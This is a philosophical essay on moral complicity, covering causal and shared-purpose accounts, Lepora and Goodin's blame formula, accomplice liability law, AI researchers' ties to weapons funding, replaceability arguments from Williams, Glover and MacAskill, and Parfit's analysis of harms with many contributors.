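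Bazargan-Forward thinks some cases are counterexamples to every causal account of complicity. In one, a villain asks local criminals for money to hire a hitman. Hundreds of them make small donations, which add up to far more than he needs, and the hitman carries out the killing. No single donation was necessary or sufficient. Kaiserman could answer that each donation belongs to some group of donations just large enough to pay the fee. But that answer may count too many donations as causes, because it seems to include even a banknote that was never spent. Gardner would presumably say that whoever gave that banknote only tried to help.

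Bazargan-Forward argues that the donor can still be liable. When one person sets a goal and another agrees to pursue it on their behalf, the person who set the goal can become responsible for what the other foreseeably does, whether or not they caused it. This view is close to Kutz's, but it bases responsibility on authorising someone to act rather than on intending to do one's part.

This can't be the only way to become complicit, though. In another of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a woman with a grudge against a bank sees a robbery in progress and a patrol car coming. She stops the police by pretending to need help, and the robbers get away without ever knowing she was there. American and English law would treat her as an accomplice. She shares no plan with the robbers and nobody is acting on her behalf, so her responsibility must come from what she caused. If the donor whose money stayed in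 the barrel is responsible for the murder at all, his responsibility must come from joining in.

### Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose

Catholic moral theologians have long divided complicity differently, by whether the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Helping with a wrong is formal cooperation if the helper shares that purpose and material cooperation otherwise. In the classic statement of this distinction, the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori holds that formal cooperation is always wrong but material cooperation is sometimes permissible.

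Material cooperation is permissible only if what the helper does is not wrong in itself and he has a proportionate reason for doing it. The reason must be stronger if the wrong is graver, his help is closer to it, or the wrongdoer can't easily manage without him. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint easily meets both conditions. Theologians argued at length about a servant who carries the ladder so that his master can climb through a window and rape a young woman. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that the servant committed no mortal sin if he acted from fear of dismissal or of his master's angry looks.

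Sharing a purpose doesn't require sharing a motive. A getaway driver may care only about his fee, but he gets no fee unless the robbery succeeds, so he intends it to succeed. Carl may be different if he has already been paid and doesn't care whether the enemy uses the gun. He would then be cooperating materially but would still fail the test, since the profit on one gun doesn't justify helping with a murder.

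The division makes permissibility depend partly on what the helper wants. The theologians could forbid one person to do a job and allow another to do exactly the same work for the same employer. Scanlon would probably say that their different aims affect how we should judge them as people, not what each may do. The division seems easier to defend as a claim about blame. Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, argue that people who share an intention to do wrong are normally more to blame than people who bring about the same wrong by each responding to what the others do. They reason that each person who shares the intention becomes implicated in the others' will. But this applies only to people who have formed an intention together, and someone can approve of a customer's aims without doing that.

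### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Aid workers often can't feed the hungry without also feeding a warlord's men. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong is still wrong in itself, even when it is the right thing to do overall because it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

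Lepora and Goodin (2017) use "complicity" more narrowly than most people do. In a summary of their book, they define it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are all principals, each fully responsible. People whose involvement has no causal effect aren't complicit, however bad it looks. Kutz's airmen would presumably count as principals in the bombing, so Lepora and Goodin can hold them fully responsible without calling them complicit.

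The book puts its formula in words, which a set of reading notes, *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, copies out. The "pro tanto blameworthiness for an act of complicity" is a function of four factors. ("Pro tanto" means before taking account of anything that might outweigh it.)

- **Badness of principal wrongdoing.** This is how bad the wrong is, and not how much the wrongdoer is to blame for it.
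- **Responsibility for contributory act.** The helper must have acted voluntarily, and must have known, or been able and obliged to find out, both that he was contributing and that the main act was wrong.
- **Extent of contribution.** This covers how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, whether it could be reversed, and what part the helper had in the planning.
- **Extent of shared purpose with principal wrongdoer.** A helper can be to blame without sharing the purpose, but sharing it makes him worse.

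An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula in symbols, where CB is blameworthiness for complicity and the other letters stand for the responsibility, badness, contribution and shared purpose factors:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

Responsibility appears in both halves, so if it is zero the whole result is zero, which is how the clerk at gunpoint can be complicit but blameless. It also matters that the measure is how bad the act is rather than how much the wrongdoer is to blame, because the two can differ. If Jim shoots a stranger because Sam will otherwise kill Jim's wife, Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress.

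To illustrate the formula, suppose a company makes guided bombs and sells them to a government that drops them on a crowded market. One designer wants the government to succeed. Another does the same work equally well but regrets how the government uses the bombs. A cleaner tidies their office and has only a vague idea who the customers are. The scores below are invented. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10.

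| Employee | RF | BF | CF | SP | Calculation | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer who shares the purpose | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 + 5 | 9 |
| Designer who regrets it | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 + 0 | 4 |
| Cleaner | 0.5 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 + 0 | 0.05 |

The order seems right, but the gaps between the scores mean very little, because the formula doesn't set how large the shared purpose score should be compared with the others. If it ran from 0 to 1, the willing designer would get 0.5 for shared purpose and 4.5 in total, hardly more than her regretful colleague.

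The choice of scale can even change who is more to blame. Another cleaner might know exactly who buys the bombs and be delighted about it. If she is fully responsible, a shared purpose score of 5 gives her a total of 5.1, making her more to blame than the regretful designer, but a score of 0.5 gives her 0.6, making her much less to blame. Whether an enthusiastic cleaner is worse than a reluctant bomb designer is a moral question that the formula can settle only after someone has chosen the scales. The formula is reliable when one person scores at least as high as another on every factor, as the willing designer does compared with the regretful one, but the ranking in those cases is usually obvious without it.

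The second half of the formula is also odd because it multiplies shared purpose by responsibility but not by badness. Taken literally, wholeheartedly sharing a bicycle thief's purpose adds as much blame as wholeheartedly sharing the market bomber's. Lepora and Goodin could avoid this by building badness into the shared purpose score, but then the symbols would no longer show how the factors combine. The formula is more useful as a checklist, because people using it have to consider knowledge, contribution and purpose separately.

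### What the law requires of an accomplice

In English and American law, complicity is a way of becoming guilty of someone else's crime rather than a separate crime, so an accomplice to murder is guilty of murder. The law has never settled what mental state an accomplice must have. In 1938 the American judge Learned Hand required an accomplice to act with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Others think it is enough for accomplices to know that their help will enable the crime, and still others think the requirement should vary with the crime. Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, lists federal appeals courts that have given contradictory answers on whether knowledge is enough, including one that gave two different answers in 1962 alone. *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* (2024) notes that scholars also disagree sharply about whether an accomplice must causally contribute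 to the crime.

The difference matters for Carl. Under a 1959 English judgment, a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he does not care whether the victim lives or dies. Under Hand's test, he might well escape liability.

The US Supreme Court considered much more remote help in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), a civil case. A gunman acting for Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. They claimed that the companies knew Islamic State was using their services to recruit and raise money, recommended its material through their algorithms, and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the companies had dealt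 with Islamic State at arm's length, as they did with a billion other users. The Court said a supplier might still be liable if it offered a routine service in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group would be enough for liability.

Two years later, in Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos, the Court applied this reasoning to guns. Mexico claimed that American manufacturers knew some dealers were selling illegally to traffickers who supplied the drug cartels, and kept supplying those dealers. The Court, again unanimous, found that Mexico had alleged indifference at most, and hadn't plausibly alleged that the manufacturers wanted the illegal sales to happen and acted to bring them about. So a company that sells to everyone on the same terms, knowing only that some buyers will do harm, is fairly safe from this kind of claim. Neither ruling protects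 Carl, who knows which customer is planning a murder. The rulings also don't settle whether indifferent suppliers deserve blame, which on Lepora and Goodin's account they could.

Kaiserman would abolish accomplice liability in the criminal law. He has three complaints about it:

- **It ignores how much someone helped.** American courts have confirmed that a person who holds a thief's baby while he empties the till is guilty of theft. An English court remarked that a man who says "oh goody" on hearing of a plan to kill is guilty of murder. Judges can often give minor helpers lighter sentences, but in England murder carries a mandatory life sentence. In a survey there, nearly 80% of people thought murder charges inappropriate for those who help or encourage others to kill.
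- **It makes the helper's guilt depend on the principal's.** If someone hands a friend a loaded gun, swears that it holds only blanks and encourages him to fire it at a third person, the friend commits no murder, so there is no murder to be an accomplice to. Yet the person who lied about the gun seems worse than Carl. (The law has ways round this, which Kaiserman finds unsatisfactory.)
- **It convicts people of crimes they didn't commit.** Kaiserman thinks this is simply unjust, however bad their own conduct was.

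Kaiserman proposes that for every crime of causing a harm, there should be another crime of contributing to that harm. Carl would be guilty of contributing to a death, and how responsible he was would depend partly on how much he contributed. To measure Carl's contribution, Kaiserman divides the probability of the death given Carl's act by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the death had a 10% chance given the gun sale, a 50% chance given that an informer revealed the victim's address, and a 40% chance given the enemy's determination. Carl's share is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4), or 10%, and the informer's is 50%. If guns had been scarce and the victim easy to find, Carl's share would have been larger.

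The complaint about convicting people of crimes they didn't commit is strong, and the new offence would describe Carl's conduct more accurately. The measure of contribution is harder to accept, because Carl's share would shrink if a court also counted a getaway driver as a cause, even though nothing about Carl had changed. Blomberg would object that someone who foresees and intends a death can be fully to blame for it, however many other causes it has. Kaiserman could still keep the new offence and let judges decide, without a formula, how much each person contributed.

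### AI researchers as "implicated" in weapons

The summary of Lepora and Goodin's book gives two examples about surveillance. A researcher who develops a better face recognition algorithm contributes to harm that others later do with it, but may not be to blame. Consultants who adapt and install a system so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are principal wrongdoers. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) discuss people more like the researcher. In *The implicated scientist*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, they argue that AI researchers are "implicated" in the harm done by weapons that use AI.

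Michael Rothberg uses the term "implicated subjects" for people who have some power and privilege but don't do the harm directly. They help to sustain, live within, inherit or benefit from an unjust system that they didn't start and don't control.

Much of the evidence concerns money. The US Department of Defense has funded AI research since the 1960s. A study of its calls for grant proposals between 2007 and 2023 found signs that even "basic" research had a better chance of funding if it suited the department's aims, and some calls gave credit for training students for the defence workforce. The potential value of the department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million to $4,323 million between 2022 and 2023, and the later figure was 95% of the federal total. Technology companies also link academic research to the military, since they contribute about a quarter of the papers at academic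 AI conferences and several of them work with armies or weapons manufacturers.

This is good evidence that the field as a whole has close ties to the military, but much weaker evidence about any particular researcher. Someone who studies medical images with a civilian grant might count as implicated because military money helped to build the field and she enjoys its high salaries. But that is not the kind of causal contribution Gardner requires, and she lacks the intention Kutz requires, which is to do her part in a bombing.

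So being implicated can't be the same as being to blame, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say they aren't assigning blame or guilt. They want researchers to recognise their position and use whatever influence it gives them. They recommend refusing military funding and organising with colleagues, while accepting that a student has less freedom to refuse than a tenured professor. They say researchers who can't avoid military funding should consider collective action to sabotage the military's use of their work, which is a lot to ask of people who may have done nothing blameworthy.

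Implication can still lead to blame. Once a researcher learns that a weapons programme is using her work, she can no longer plead ignorance, and if she keeps helping she may meet Lepora and Goodin's conditions for responsibility. Whether she is complicit would then depend partly on what the weapons were for. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia believe that killing a human being is always a profound and irreparable harm. Someone who thinks that a country may defend itself by force could accept all their evidence and still deny that a researcher who improves its air defences is complicit, because on that view there may be no wrong for her to take part in.

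## When someone else would have done it anyway

People who don't want to help make weapons are often told that refusing would change nothing, because somebody else would do the work. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, has a family to support and no job. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist also dislikes them, but he points out that the laboratory will stay open if George refuses. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder than George would.

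Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, picked at random, in response to recent protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as a foreign visitor, the chance to shoot one of the captives himself. If he does, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

Bernard Williams describes both men in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart.

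### Negative responsibility and integrity

Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, will normally say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thinks this commits them to a strong doctrine of negative responsibility. Under this doctrine, if Jim chooses to refuse, knowing that twenty people will die instead of one, he is responsible for the worse outcome. The dead captives' relatives could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented it.

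Williams objects that the utilitarian description leaves out Pedro. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill twenty people, but Jim won't have made him do it. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. The soldiers have aims of their own, and Jim's refusal only gives them an opportunity to act on those aims. Williams's objection doesn't depend on the claim that Jim would merely be failing to act. He thinks the distinction between action and inaction matters a great deal but is too unclear to settle cases like this, and Jim could hardly say that the captives were none of his business.

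Williams uses "integrity" to mean the connection between what a person does and the commitments around which he has built his life. A utilitarian treats George's opposition to chemical weapons as one possible source of satisfaction among many, which George must set aside if other people's satisfactions outweigh it. On this view, the plans of the laboratory and the zealous chemist largely determine what George ought to do with his life. Williams thinks it is absurd to expect a man to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's choices make the calculation come out against them.

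Williams thinks a utilitarian can't excuse George from the job by counting how miserable it would make him. If taking the job is for the best, then George's guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards, and utilitarians have good reason to ignore irrational feelings altogether. Otherwise they would also have to count a prejudiced majority's discomfort at the sight of a harmless minority, which might justify removing the minority if the majority were large and prejudiced enough.

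Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim. He doesn't fully explain the difference, but he suggests it may depend on how far an objection to killing people is just an objection to their being killed. He also asks whether it matters that the captives are standing in front of Jim, while the people George's work might kill are hypothetical or far away. The size of the benefit probably matters too, since Jim can be fairly sure of saving nineteen lives and George can only hope to slow down some research.

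### Is integrity self-indulgent?

If Jim refuses in order to keep his integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. He may seem to care more about his own feelings than about the people against the wall. Williams calls this the charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness". Persson made much the same complaint about people who worry more about their own wrongs than about everyone else's.

He answers that the charge persuades only people who already accept it. It treats Jim's revulsion as merely an unpleasant experience. If Jim is a utilitarian, he already agrees that one man's discomfort counts for almost nothing against nineteen lives, so the charge adds nothing. If he isn't, his revulsion expresses a belief that it would be wrong to shoot an innocent man. That belief may be false, but calling Jim squeamish doesn't show that it is.

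In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams traces the phrase in its title to Jonathan Glover. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) thinks Williams's answer has serious limits. People can discount some of their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may consider their medical benefits and decide that his first reaction was excessive. It's also hard to tell which feelings express moral beliefs. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel the same guilt as a believer about lying in bed on a Sunday morning. Glover is right about both points, but they show only that Jim should examine his revulsion before he acts on it, and Williams doesn't deny that.

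Glover does better when he imagines how Jim might explain himself. If Jim said that he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a splendid trait that had too strong a hold on him. But suppose Jim said that he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams before he left for South America, and so understood that he should keep his integrity even if nineteen people he could have saved would die. Glover compares this Jim to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who is in a lake of fire after a wicked life. Her only good deed was to give a beggar an onion, and an angel is using that onion to pull her out. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

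So whether Jim is self-indulgent depends on why he refuses. If he refuses because of the man he would have to shoot, he may be making a terrible mistake, but not a selfish one.

### A killer with a backup

A person who only does what was going to happen anyway may seem merely to let it happen, and some philosophers have tried to define allowing harm in roughly this way. On the simplest version, a person does harm if the harm wouldn't have occurred had he never existed, and allows it if it would have occurred anyway. This correctly counts holding a swimmer's head under water as doing harm, and watching a swimmer drown as allowing it.

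Frances Howard-Snyder gives a counterexample to this test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Franz is an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. The test therefore implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing in this case".

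Kagan shows that the test can also go wrong in the opposite direction. A prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses and the prince starves. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, but the king clearly lets him die rather than killing him.

Howard-Snyder uses another case against Bennett's test, under which a person allows a harm rather than doing it if most of the ways they could have behaved would have led to it. An assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Almost anything Sassan does will lead to Victor's death, so on Bennett's test he only allows the death, even though he fires the bullet that kills Victor.

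Bennett replied that we should ask why Victor died at that exact moment. If Sassan had hesitated, Victor would have died slightly later, so perhaps Sassan does harm after all. But we can change the story so that Baxter would fire at the same instant. It seems better to conclude that Sassan killed Victor, regardless of what Baxter planned.

What Baxter would have done has some bearing on how strong Sassan's reasons were. Other things being equal, there is more reason to spare Victor if he will then live than if Baxter will shoot him immediately. For a consequentialist, this may be all there is to say about whether the shot was permissible. Someone who believes in a constraint against killing will add that Victor had a right not to be shot by Sassan, and that Baxter's readiness to shoot him didn't cancel it. Victor would have died anyway only if Sassan had stepped aside, and Sassan knew he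 could turn his gun on Baxter instead.

Baxter's presence doesn't reduce Sassan's blame. Baxter is in the same position as Black in Frankfurt's example, who was ready to interfere with Jones but never needed to. Sassan wanted Victor dead and acted on that wish, as he would have done if Baxter had been in another country.

Jim is different because his only reason to shoot would be what Pedro will otherwise do. The fact that someone else would have done the harm can reduce a person's blame if he acted for that reason and had good grounds for believing it. It doesn't reduce the blame of someone who acted for other reasons, as Gardner argued about the arms dealer.

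### Glover's weapons scientist

Glover's main example is a scientist like George, who admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons but correctly says that someone else will do it if he doesn't. (An AI company can say the same about its rivals.) Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, run a gas chamber at Belsen or be the chief torturer for the South African police. Few people would take the excuse seriously in those cases, but he thinks it is very hard to refute if we judge acts by their consequences.

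His most promising reply is that taking the job has other consequences:

- The scientist could do useful research elsewhere. The other applicants may care less about being useful, so the world may lose more by having him in the weapons laboratory than by having one of them there.
- If he refuses on principle, he may make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues. Applicants who fail to get the job will merely complain about the lack of jobs in science.
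- He can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without getting sacked, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may also come to despise himself, and Glover thinks people generally need some self-respect in order to behave well.

These are good reasons, but Glover admits that they aren't always decisive. Suppose the scientist is so obscure that nobody will notice whether he refuses, and he has a large family, little money and almost no chance of finding any other job, let alone a useful one. Glover thinks we should accept the excuse unless the side effects are bad enough to outweigh it. He would rather do that than adopt Solzhenitsyn's "not through me" as a principle, which he thinks lets people avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it.

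### MacAskill on choosing a career

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies the same reasoning to ordinary jobs. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she would save ten lives a week and the next applicant would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. She could instead take a high-paying job and give away two thirds of her salary. Someone else would have taken that job too, but hardly anyone else would have donated the money, so nearly all the good her donations do is due to her.

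MacAskill argues that this can hold even if the lucrative job is harmful. Sophie might work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. If she refused, another engineer would do the work, and the company would emit at least as much carbon dioxide. She might reduce its emissions a little, since she cares about them and a typical petroleum engineer doesn't. So nobody would be worse off, and the people who received her donations would be better off. He thinks all of the world's poorest people would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. He compares her to Jim, whose victim would have died anyway.

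Sometimes replacing another person changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat may harm the poor by making prices less stable, and the people she harms will be different from those her replacement would have harmed. If she does less damage than her replacement would have, MacAskill compares her to the bystander who turns the trolley. If she does as much damage or more, he compares her to someone who bombs a munitions factory and foresees that civilians will die. In that case, he thinks the benefit must be much greater than the harm, and he accepts that killing 100 civilians to save 101 would be wrong.

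MacAskill doesn't recommend working as a hit man, a concentration camp guard or a child trafficker. He thinks decent people would probably fail at such jobs and discredit philanthropy by trying, and that there are much stronger objections that don't depend on consequences. The most obvious is that a hit man intends the death, while the engineer and the trader only foresee harm. But Jim intends to kill too, and MacAskill thinks Jim should shoot. A hit man who gives his fee to charity, and whose victim would have died anyway, seems to be in a similar position to Jim. If replaceability justifies Jim's killing but not the hit man's, some further difference must explain why.

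He defends his view with the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than somebody else would have, and almost everyone admires him. His example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that working for an evil organisation is always wrong. It is a weaker defence of Sophie if she designs refineries as well as the next engineer, because Schindler sabotaged the work as well as spending the profits on rescue.

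MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George should refuse, but says that many young people have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and that others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. If a campaigner hates petrochemical companies because she cares about the climate, and she could do more for the climate by working for one and donating her salary, he thinks she should revise her commitment. His model is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated so that he could fund Karl Marx. This argument seems to apply to George as well. If George opposes chemical weapons because they kill people, and fewer people would die if he took the job instead of the zealous chemist, his refusal also seems to rest on a mistake. Williams would presumably reply that someone can be committed to not making weapons himself, as well as to there being fewer of them.

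Critics have also questioned the comparison with a single replacement. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes a Wall Street veteran who thinks that the people in the mortgage securitisation industry could never collectively undo the harm they caused, even if they gave away everything they had earned. MacAskill could answer that one trader's decision affects only a tiny part of that harm. But if thousands of traders each gave that answer, they could all be right about themselves while the industry did far more harm than good.

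Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the displaced person goes on to displace someone else. If Sophie takes the engineering job, the next applicant takes a job elsewhere, the person who would have had that job takes another, and so on. We would have to follow the whole chain to know what difference Sophie makes. For example, the person she displaced might take a similar job with another oil company.

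The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Todd and MacAskill helped to found, later retreated from the argument it had made popular. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it says that people who fit a job well probably aren't especially replaceable in it, and that people need a much more detailed analysis before they can be confident of having little impact. The charity suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

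*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) considers whether it matters that someone else would take a job that may do harm if you didn't. An employer usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so an offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, that counts against accepting. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that frontier AI companies are short of skilled people, in which case an extra employee means that more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would get done anyway.

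### One post and three levels of risk

An invented example shows how much depends on whether someone else would fill a post. Suppose a firm's work could cause a disaster, and the yearly risk is 1.9% if a careful applicant takes a certain post, 2.0% if a careless one does and 1.8% if it stays empty. The careful applicant has an offer. If she refuses, a careless person will fill the post with probability p, and otherwise it will stay empty.

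If she accepts, the risk is 1.9%. If she refuses, it is 2.0p + 1.8(1 − p), or (1.8 + 0.2p)%. Accepting therefore changes the risk by 0.1 − 0.2p percentage points, which is a reduction only if p is greater than 0.5.

| p | Risk if she refuses | Risk if she accepts | Change from accepting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.84% | 1.9% | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 1.88% | 1.9% | +0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.90% | 1.9% | 0 |
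| 0.7 | 1.94% | 1.9% | −0.04 |
| 1 | 2.00% | 1.9% | −0.10 |

Suppose p is 0.4, but she wants the salary and persuades herself it is 0.7. She will think she is reducing the risk of disaster by 1 in 2,500 each year, when she is actually increasing it by 1 in 5,000. She may be sincere, because nobody can observe p directly, and people who want a job can easily find reasons to think someone else would take it.

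She may also overestimate how much more careful she is than her replacement would be. If her replacement were as likely to be careful as careless, she would lower the risk only if p were above two thirds. If her replacement were certain to be as careful as she is, she couldn't lower the risk at all, even if she were sure that somebody would take the post. Her skill could also increase the risk. If she is so good at the job that the firm does more of its dangerous work, and the risk with her there is 1.95%, she would lower the risk only if p were above three quarters.

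An absolute constraint against taking part in such work would make this arithmetic irrelevant, because she would have to refuse even if p were 1 and refusing raised the risk from 1.9% to 2.0%. If the disaster would kill a million people, that increase means an average of 1,000 extra deaths a year, which is a lot of deaths to accept in order to avoid taking part. Glover also objects that replaceability can excuse so many kinds of act that anyone who uses absolute prohibitions to block the excuse will need a very long list of them. He doesn't know how we would decide what belongs on the list.

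Most defenders of constraints are less strict, though. If the applicant needed to lower the risk by at least 0.08 points to justify taking part, she could accept only if p were above 0.9. This moderate constraint would also protect her against some wishful thinking, because she would have to overestimate p by much more before she wrongly accepted.

Unlike a constraint, integrity gives an applicant a reason to refuse the weapons job only if the work would violate his own commitments. George has this reason, but the zealous chemist does not. Anyone who thinks the zealous chemist should also refuse must appeal to a constraint or to consequences.

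### If every applicant reasons this way

Suppose ten careful people apply for the post and nobody else wants it. Each assumes that the others are careless and will take it if she doesn't, so each is willing to accept. The post is then always filled, and the risk is 1.9%. If all ten had refused, the risk would have been 1.8%. Each was right that somebody else would take the post, but only because the others reasoned the same way.

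Glover doesn't think it helps to ask the natural question, "what if everyone did that?" He takes his reason from David Lyons, which is that the answer depends on how we describe the act. It would be bad if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But George proposes to do so only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and asking what would happen if everyone followed that rule should give the same answer as asking about George alone. We could forbid George to consider what other people are likely to do, but then following the test can lead to disaster. A country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and be destroyed when no other country disarmed.

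The same problem limits what the ten applicants can achieve. If a careless eleventh applicant would accept the post whatever the others do, the ten raise the risk to 2.0% by all refusing. Refusing together works only if enough of the people who could fill the post join in.

But applicants can sometimes change p, by agreeing to refuse or by persuading their profession to condemn the work. Glover describes "spirals," in which the number of people behaving in a certain way affects how many others do the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Refusals might spread this way, so one that seems pointless today could make the post harder to fill next year. Public excuses might spread too. Glover concludes, half jokingly, that even when it makes no difference whether one person does something, we sometimes shouldn't say so in print.

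Suppose the applicants do agree to refuse, but one of them then takes the post. Glover thinks that not doing one's share is unfair only if it makes things harder for the others, as when one of several people pushing a car stops. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, objects that it can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. More seriously, the applicant who takes the post can no longer say that someone else would have done it. Because the others have refused, p is close to zero, so she raises the risk by almost the full 0.1 points.

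## Harms with many contributors

Some harms have hundreds or thousands of contributors, and each of them can say that his own part made little or no difference. Carl can say so if he is one of the 110 helpers who fill the bathtub. How good this excuse is depends on how the contributions combine. Sometimes each person adds a little to the total harm. Sometimes the harm happens only if enough people take part, and so many do that no single person could prevent it by withdrawing. In large organisations, people may each do part of a task without knowing what the whole task is.

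### Small additions that sum

Suppose 1,000 people each add 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000, to the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. Each person therefore adds ten expected deaths. Together they add one percentage point, or 10,000 expected deaths.

Each contributor could call his own part negligible, since 0.001 is a very small number. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thinks it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances when a great deal is at stake. His example is an American presidential election. On one estimate, a voter in a large marginal state has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding the result. If the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans by an average amount *b*, the expected benefit of one vote is 200 million × *b* ÷ 100 million, or 2*b*, before subtracting the trouble of voting.

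The 1,000 people haven't necessarily acted wrongly, because their work might also save lives. But each person's work must do enough good to justify ten expected deaths.

In this case a person's equal share of the total happens to match what he adds himself. Parfit shows that the two can differ. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, which raises a lift. Four are ready to do it, and you could either join them as a fifth or go and save ten other people alone. If you join, your equal share of the rescue is twenty lives, but you add nothing, because the miners would have been saved without you. Meanwhile, the ten other people die. A person deciding what to do should ask what his act would add.

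### The Harmless Torturers

Some contributions to a harm are too small for anyone to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each used to torture one victim by turning a switch a thousand times a day. No single turn made the pain perceptibly worse, but by the end the victim was in agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

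Surely the torturers still act wrongly. One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer slightly harms a thousand people. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raises the same issue about two real disasters, the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. Both killed and injured people, and both allegedly did slight harm to many others who noticed nothing.

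Parfit's other explanation, which doesn't depend on imperceptible pain, is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He defends this with a simpler case, in which two gunmen shoot a man at the same time and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither gunman made any difference. If we looked only at the effects of each act separately, we would have to conclude that neither gunman did anything wrong, which is absurd.

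The rule needs a limit on who belongs to the set. The victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the killing. So Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is the two gunmen.

This limit has a more controversial result when one person's act would have been enough to save the victim. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks Y should do it and harms nobody, because the man would have died anyway and only X could have prevented that. Someone who believes in a constraint against killing may agree that Y is justified, but will probably deny that Y's killing the man is "morally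 irrelevant".

### Does somebody always make the difference?

Parfit's rule is awkward for consequentialists who judge each act by its own results. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to help them. He imagines thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Many people take in enough to fall ill, but one molecule more or less doesn't seem to affect anyone's health. Each owner can therefore say that nobody would be better off if he stopped.

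Kagan considers adding duties that belong to the whole group of owners, but it isn't clear what a group's duty requires of one member, especially if it conflicts with that member's own duty. He also considers assigning each owner an equal share of the illness, but objects that belonging to a group whose acts have bad results doesn't show that your own act had any.

Kagan's own answer is that a single act has a small chance of making a large difference. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25, and reorders whenever it has sold 25. Most customers change nothing, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't know whether he is that one has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, which is one chicken on average. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a blog post on Kagan's paper, gives the general formula as 1/N × N.

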